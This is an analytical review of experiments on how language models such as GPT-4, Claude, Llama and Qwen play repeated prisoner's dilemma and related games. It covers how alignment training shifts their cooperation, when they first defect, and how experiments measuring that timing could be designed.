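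### GPT-4 over ten announced rounds

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had people play against a model in matches of known length. Their models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones have since replaced them. The prompt specified ten rounds, with 10 points for defecting alone, 8 for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The models gave one-word answers without written reasoning.

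GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds, including the last, both with a program that always cooperated and with a copy of itself. Against the same program, Claude 2 and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, defected in nine of ten rounds, so both must have first defected by round 2.

GPT-4 was much less patient after a defection. Against a program that defected in round 1 and then always cooperated, it defected in every round from the second to the last. Akata and colleagues found much the same when they changed the wording, the letters and the units for the payoffs. They describe the model as unforgiving, although its scores show that it cooperated once more with Claude 2 after being exploited.

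GPT-4 scored 90 points against that program by retaliating for the rest of the game, compared with the 72 it would have scored by forgiving the first defection. Retaliating would have earned it far fewer points against a person who stopped cooperating in response. Against a partner who retaliates this way, a person who defects from round 1 scores 55 points, one who waits until round 9 scores 79, and one who waits until round 10 scores 82. Someone who tests the partner with one defection in round 2 can therefore lose more than 20 points, even if they didn't intend to defect again.

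How long GPT-4 retaliated depended partly on how the researchers explained the other player's first defection. When they told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. In the 2023 version of the paper, they instead told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and it returned to cooperating in round 3.

Akata and colleagues also report that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when they varied the chance of another round. They suggest the model may have been unable to reason backward from the end. An unwillingness to betray a cooperative partner would also explain its last-round choices, but not why the chance of another round made no difference.

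In the human part of the study, 195 people recruited online played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten rounds of another game against GPT-4. They knew their partner might be a person or a machine, but not which. In one condition GPT-4 played as usual, and in the other it was prompted to predict the person's choice before making its own.

Mutual cooperation was slightly more common when people played with the version that made predictions, and they were more likely to think it was human. Average scores in the prisoner's dilemma did not differ. Here a form of reasoning about the partner led to more cooperation, but the measure counts only rounds in which both players cooperated, so it doesn't show whose behaviour changed.

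Every participant played GPT-4 without knowing what it was, so the experiment can't show whether people defect sooner against a machine. It could show whether the person or GPT-4 defects first in a game with a known last round. The researchers have published every choice, so anyone could count the matches in which the person defected first and record the round in which it happened.

### When a partner changes strategy

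Singh and colleagues entered language models in a tournament against 240 known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models did at least as well as the best strategies, including tit-for-tat. To measure how fast players react when their partner changes, the researchers then compared the best model with ten people in matches against a program that switched strategy partway through.

The paper's introduction gives a difference of 24.5 rounds between models and people but never defines it. The same sentence describes the models as adapting more slowly than people and as changing strategy earlier. The figure does not appear in the results, where the best model took 3.7 rounds to recover after the switch and people took 5.4, so the model was 1.7 rounds faster.

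Other parts of the comparison also conflict. In the text, people cooperate more than the model after the switch, but in the table, people cooperate 62 per cent of the time and the model 67 per cent. The table also shows the model cooperating 81 per cent of the time against programs that didn't switch and averaging 4.25 points. If this is a score per round, it is impossible, because payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 would allow at most about 3.4 at that rate of cooperation. According to the paper's ethics checklist, the research used no human subjects.

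Even a reliable version of this test would measure how quickly a player responds to its partner, not which player defects first, so the 24.5-round figure is not evidence that models defect earlier or later than people.

### Designing a fair comparison of timing

When a person plays a model, we can't tell from the match how long one player meant to wait before defecting if the other defects first, as in Selten and Stoecker's experiment. This would often happen if GPT-5 played Mao and colleagues' experienced players and waited until round 10 to defect, as it did against other models.

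If a model keeps no memory between rounds, researchers can easily find out when it would defect by showing it a history in which the person kept cooperating. People can't replay a match this way, but they can carry out their plans if their partner never defects first. A model or a simple program could play grim trigger against every person in an experiment, so that only the person could defect first.

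To test whether people defect sooner against a machine, researchers could tell half the participants that their partner is a person and the other half that it is a machine, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. All participants would need to know the number of rounds and play enough matches to learn. Researchers who don't want to deceive people could instead randomly assign them to real human or AI partners, as long as both groups came from the same place and had the same amount of time to talk. They would then count first defections only in rounds that both players had reached without defecting.

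Jiang and colleagues had people in separate rooms relay the model's choices by hand. Such experiments no longer need this. *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels, 2024) provides free software that connects language models to oTree, a common program for running economic experiments.

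## What alignment training changes

In the fullest comparison so far, alignment training made most of the small open models less cooperative in repeated games, and made at least one family defect for the first time much earlier. Those games had no known last round. Nobody seems to have compared the training stages of one model in a match of announced length, so there is no direct evidence on whether alignment training changes how close to the end a model starts defecting.

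### One model before and after training

In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues tested base, example-trained and preference- or reward-trained versions of seven model families, with models of between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds, with a stated 99 per cent chance of another round after each one, and could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

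The closest of their seven games to the usual prisoner's dilemma was a three-player "donation" game. Each player starts every round with 2 points and chooses whether to donate. In one version, a donor loses 0.6 points and each of the other two players gains 0.6. Players earn 2.6 each if everyone donates and 2 each if nobody does, while a player who keeps everything when the other two donate earns 3.2. Keeping everything always earns more in the current round, so it is equivalent to defecting.

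With 40 rounds visible, cooperation averaged 54 per cent in the base models, 14 per cent after training on examples and 10 per cent after training on preferences or rewards. The families differed a great deal:

| Family | Base | After examples | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 99.7% | 10.3% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 96.0% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (trained as Tülu 3) | 88.9% | 14.3% | 5.9% |
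| Mistral 7B (trained as Zephyr) | 47.8% | 27.4% | 15.0% |
| InternLM2 7B | 42.1% | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 8B (trained as Nemotron-Cascade) | 0.7% | 4.5% | 2.8% |

The seven base models cooperated 54 per cent of the time on average, but their rates varied widely. Three cooperated at least 89 per cent of the time, while the two newest, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, hardly ever did. The other two, Mistral and InternLM2, could have been choosing at random. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 cooperated so rarely that training could hardly lower their rates, and Qwen3 cooperated slightly more after training.

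These rates also limit how late the first defection can come. A player cooperates in every round before its first defection, so one that cooperates in 10 per cent of 200 rounds must defect by round 21. On average, the models trained on preferences or rewards therefore first defected by about round 20.

The bounds on SmolLM2's average first-defection round are tight enough to show that it defected earlier after alignment training. The base version defected so rarely that at least a third of its players must have completed all 200 rounds without defecting, so its average was round 67 or later. The average was at most about 22 after training on examples and at most about 10 after preference training. Before any alignment training, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 first defected by about rounds 4 and 2 on average. Backward induction can't explain any of these results, because the models had no information about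 a last round.

### Cooperation without attention to the payoffs

The base models that cooperated most may not have been responding to the payoffs at all. SmolLM2's base version cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time in all five games where every player has the same two options, whatever the payoffs. But it claimed close to the minimum in the traveler's dilemma, where each player claims an amount, the lower claimant gets a bonus, and cooperating means claiming a lot. A model that always chose the first option would play this way if the prompts listed cooperation first in the five games and the lowest claim first in the traveler's dilemma. If training only made such a model respond to the rules, the change could be mistaken for a reduced tendency to cooperate.

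The alignment-trained models responded more to the payoffs. In the public goods game, their contributions fell by about 10 percentage points as contributing became more expensive, compared with 3 points for the base models.

However, the trained models earned fewer points on average than the base models, even though their prompt gave them the goal of earning long-run points. In the donation game, a player who defects against two grim-trigger partners saves the cost of donating once. Even with the payoffs least favourable to cooperation, the player then loses a tenth of that cost in every later round. With a 99 per cent chance of another round, there are 99 later rounds on average, so the total loss is almost ten times the saving. A player who pursued long-run points well would therefore have tried to establish cooperation at every setting. The trained models' play looks more like the one-round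 calculation that Qwen3 wrote out in Jung and colleagues' experiment than like better instrumental rationality.

The direction of the change also depends on the game. Zephyr, the final trained version of Mistral, cooperated less than its base model in the donation game (15 per cent, down from 48) but far more in the public goods game (89 per cent, up from 48). In a single round of either game, a player earns more by keeping their points. It's hard to see how a general tendency to defect or to cooperate, learned in training, could explain both results.

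### Longer records and later stages of training

Earlier work found that models often cooperate less when they can see more past rounds. In *Coopshift*, this effect was stronger after alignment training. Averaged over six games, showing models 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after training on examples, and 11 points after training on preferences or rewards.

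About 70 per cent of the added decline had already appeared after training on examples, and the further increase from 8 to 11 points is small enough to be due to chance. One family, InternLM2, showed the opposite pattern, with cooperation falling by about 8 points in the base version and by only 2 or 3 in the trained ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a trained model may withdraw cooperation more readily after a partner defects, giving its partners a reason to do the same. This could prolong a breakdown of cooperation but not start one, as with the effect of a longer record in general.

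The researchers also followed the Qwen3 family through seven stages of training by the chip company Nvidia. These are its cooperation rates over five games, with 40 rounds visible:

| Latest training | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46% |
| Example answers | 45% |
| Human preferences | 39% |
| Following instructions | 53% |
| Mathematics | 54% |
| Programming | 53% |
| Software repair | 52% |

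Training appears to lower cooperation if the comparison stops after the human-preference stage, but to raise it slightly if the comparison continues to the end of training. Rewards for correct mathematics and working code also made little difference. If training a model to solve problems made it more focused on points, cooperation should have fallen in those stages. However, these results come from only one model family, and its base version already defected almost always in the donation game.

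### Telling a model that this is the last round

One test in *Coopshift* does mention a last round. Liu and colleagues gave every model version the same invented records of play, said it was round 41 and asked for a single choice. In one prompt, they said the match would end after this round. In the other, they gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and added that the choice would be visible later and that the goal was long-run points.

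The table shows how much more the models cooperated, in percentage points, when the match was likely to continue than when it was not. A model that takes into account the chance of the match ending should have a positive number.

| Game | Base | After examples | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | −0.8 | +5.5 | +4.4 |
| Public goods | −0.1 | +2.5 | −3.9 |
| Shared resource | +6.2 | +14.0 | +25.1 |

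The donation game results weakly suggest that training makes models notice the end of the game. But the effect in trained models varied across model families with a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points, so with only seven families, the true average effect could easily be zero. The clearest pattern comes from the shared-resource game, in which players decide how much to take from a common stock, though the families still differed widely after the final stage of training.

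The models also cooperated surprisingly often in the last round, even though they had just read that it was the last. In the donation game, the three versions together cooperated 61 per cent of the time. Even if the base models always cooperated, the trained versions must have averaged at least 41 per cent, several times their rate in the 200-round matches. Unlike the matches, the test did not ask for a written reason. Many of its invented records also showed cooperative partners, whereas the trained models in the real matches faced copies of themselves that had mostly stopped cooperating.

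The averages cover 22 histories, including some in which the partners had never cooperated. Measuring endgame defection would require comparing only the histories in which everybody had cooperated.

In a related test using real records from the public goods game, training did not make the models defect reliably in an announced last round. The trained versions still contributed about 35 per cent of the time, and they contributed 12 to 16 percentage points more often when the record was hidden. A player who cared only about its own score would contribute nothing in either case.

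### Inside Llama 3

Another approach is to look inside a model for the tendency to cooperate. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, used a technique that estimates which answer the model favours at each layer. They applied it to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

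The model leaned towards defecting through the first three quarters of its layers. Its probability of cooperating then rose sharply, reaching 95 per cent near the end, but fell to 39 per cent at the last layer. In 50-round matches against a copy of itself, it cooperated only about 2 per cent of the time when asked for a one-word answer.

The base version leaned towards cooperation earlier, reached about 99 per cent and did not reverse. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the cooperative tendency comes from the original training on text, and that instruction tuning restrains it. This agrees with the *Coopshift* result for Llama 3.1, in which the base model usually cooperated and the trained versions usually defected, even though different organisations had trained them.

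The comparison uses only one pair of models, and the researchers ran it with an older set of prompts than the one they used for their main results. They also left out the formatting that marks conversation turns, which instruction-tuned models are trained with.

The tendency also seems to depend on particular words. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the options "Circle" and "Square", the instruction-tuned model no longer swung towards cooperation in the late rounds. Three larger instruction-tuned models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, had cooperated in every round under the original names but cooperated only 36 to 52 per cent of the time under the new ones. The base model may have absorbed from text something closer to a tendency to choose the word "cooperate" than to a willingness to forgo points.

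It is also uncertain how well the internal measurements predict behaviour. The paper reports that the size of the final correction matches how three models play when they reason step by step. But for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it treats a distance of zero from equilibrium as full cooperation, although it defines zero as constant defection. When this error is corrected, the match disappears, because the model that leaned most strongly towards cooperation at the last layer defected most.

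That Llama model also cooperated in all 50 rounds when it answered directly, but defected in almost every round when it reasoned first. Its training was the same in both cases, so a model's training alone is not enough to predict when it will defect. These matches had no announced end either, and the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium.

### Explaining the differences between developers

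Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training may be why the large Claude models cooperate in the last round. The evidence is a comparison between developers, whose models also differ in size, design and original training data. Cooperation rates among base models ranged from under 1 to almost 100 per cent in the donation game, so models can differ widely before alignment training. Some of the difference between Claude and Gemini could also predate that training.

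The results from open models don't refute the suggestion, because those models are far smaller than Claude and their developers trained them on different examples and for different goals. The four large Claude models also played very similarly. A shared approach to training could explain this, but they may also share much of their original data. Testing the suggestion would require running the base versions of Claude, which Anthropic does not publish.

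### Training a model to be rational or moral

Training can change how a model plays when that is its purpose. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each. In the "rational" version's examples, the player chose whatever earned it the most. In the "moral" version's examples, the player gave half the weight to its own expected points and half to what it would earn if its partner followed the same strategy.

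The game was a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which one player moved first and the other saw that move before choosing. The table averages over six sets of payoffs, and the human figures come from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

| Player | Cooperates when moving first | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
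| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| "Rational" GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| "Moral" GPT-4o | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The experiment has only one round, so it can't show when in a match a model would defect. But a player who moves second, after its partner has cooperated, has much the same incentive to defect as a player in the last round of a cooperative match. The untrained GPT-4o almost never defected in this position, which is consistent with its not defecting in round 10 of Pal and colleagues' matches. After training on 400 examples, the "rational" version always defected there.

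Under the moral rule, a player also has no reason to defect in the last round of a repeated game, whatever it believes about its partner. If it thinks the partner will cooperate in that round with probability *q*, then with the usual payoffs cooperating is worth ½(3*q*) + ½(3) and defecting is worth ½(4*q* + 1) + ½(1). Cooperating is worth ½(1 − *q*) more, which is never negative. The backward-induction argument for defecting in earlier rounds therefore lacks its first step.

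Lu and colleagues only partly succeeded in training a model to act rationally. Their "rational" version always cooperated when it moved first, even when its stated beliefs favored defecting. In the game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, those beliefs gave an expected score of about 28 points for cooperating and 50 for defecting. The researchers think the cause may be their training examples, many of which had cooperation as the best first move. The model seems to have learned that pattern along with, or instead of, the calculation. A model trained on endgames could likewise learn to defect in round 10 without learning the reasoning behind it.

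Without any such training, two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly ever cooperated in the same game. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be a by-product of training for reasoning. But they compared finished products, so the doubt about Affonso's data applies here too.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained models with rewards instead of examples while they played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some rewards depended on whether an action broke a moral rule, and others on its consequences, following utilitarian ethics. The training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other two-player games.

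Rewarding a model for the two players' combined points would remove the usual reason to defect near the end of the game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator produces a total of 6, while defecting produces 5. Against a defector, cooperating produces 5 and defecting produces 2. Cooperating therefore earns the higher reward in every round, including the last.

It is less clear how well such training generalizes. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that both projects used a narrow set of games, and that Tennant and colleagues' test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned something general. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training with moral rewards on numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated settings. This happened after training on repeated public goods games but not on two-player games of reciprocity,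 which include the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether trained models are less like people

Training might also move a model closer to human play or further from it. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected almost 26 million choices made by 208,000 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. They measured how much probability different models gave to the answers people had chosen.

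Base models nearly always predicted people better than their trained counterparts did. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has grown across generations of the Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. However, Centaur, a model further trained on the results of human experiments, predicted people better than its starting model did, even in experiments it had not seen.

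*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) comes closer to addressing when players defect. It compared how well base models and their alignment-trained counterparts predicted a person's next choice from the history of the match. The data included the ten-round prisoner's dilemmas that 195 people played against GPT-4 in Akata and colleagues' experiment. Across these matches and another ten-round game, the base model predicted better in 81 of 94 pairs.

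In single-round games the result reversed, and the trained model predicted better in 57 of 71 pairs. The same pattern appeared within repeated bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, where trained models predicted round 1 better and base models predicted later rounds better. Shapira and colleagues could not run this check on the prisoner's dilemma, because every player faces the same situation in round 1. They also do not report separate results for the last rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

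They explain the pattern by a "normative" bias, in which trained models expect people to behave as they should. In a prisoner's dilemma, "should" could mean cooperating, which the people who rate a model's answers tend to approve of, or defecting, which is the equilibrium. So even if the bias is real, we can't tell from it whether a trained model would expect the first defection too early or too late.

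A model that correctly predicts people will defect in round 8 could still cooperate to the end when it plays the game itself. Neither study shows that a base model playing for itself would defect when people do.

### How to measure the effect on timing

The missing experiment would have every training stage of one model play a prisoner's dilemma with an announced number of rounds. OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and Nemotron-Cascade are good candidates because their developers have released the intermediate versions. Researchers would use the usual payoffs, give the options neutral names and list them in random order, so that a preference for the word "cooperate" or for the first option could not be mistaken for patience.

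Researchers could show the model histories of unbroken cooperation and read off the probability it gives to defecting in each of the ten rounds, instead of running whole matches. These probabilities give the full distribution of the round in which the model first defects against a partner who never defects first. Shapira and colleagues read choices from probabilities in this way and found that base models gave usable answers only when the prompt ended in a fixed format, so each training stage would need testing in more than one format.

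The average round of first defection would not be enough to show what training changed. In a ten-round game, a base model that ignores the rules and cooperates half the time would first defect in round 2 on average. If its trained version had a 2 per cent chance of defecting in each of the first nine rounds and a 90 per cent chance in the tenth, its average would be about round 9. Judged by that average alone, training would appear to have made the model more patient, although it had also taught the model to defect in the last round.

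Changing only the announced match length at each stage of training would show when a model starts to respond to the end of the match, and whether later stages move defection to round 9 or earlier. Testing each stage with and without written reasoning would show whether training changes the model's willingness to defect or only how it plays once it starts to reason.
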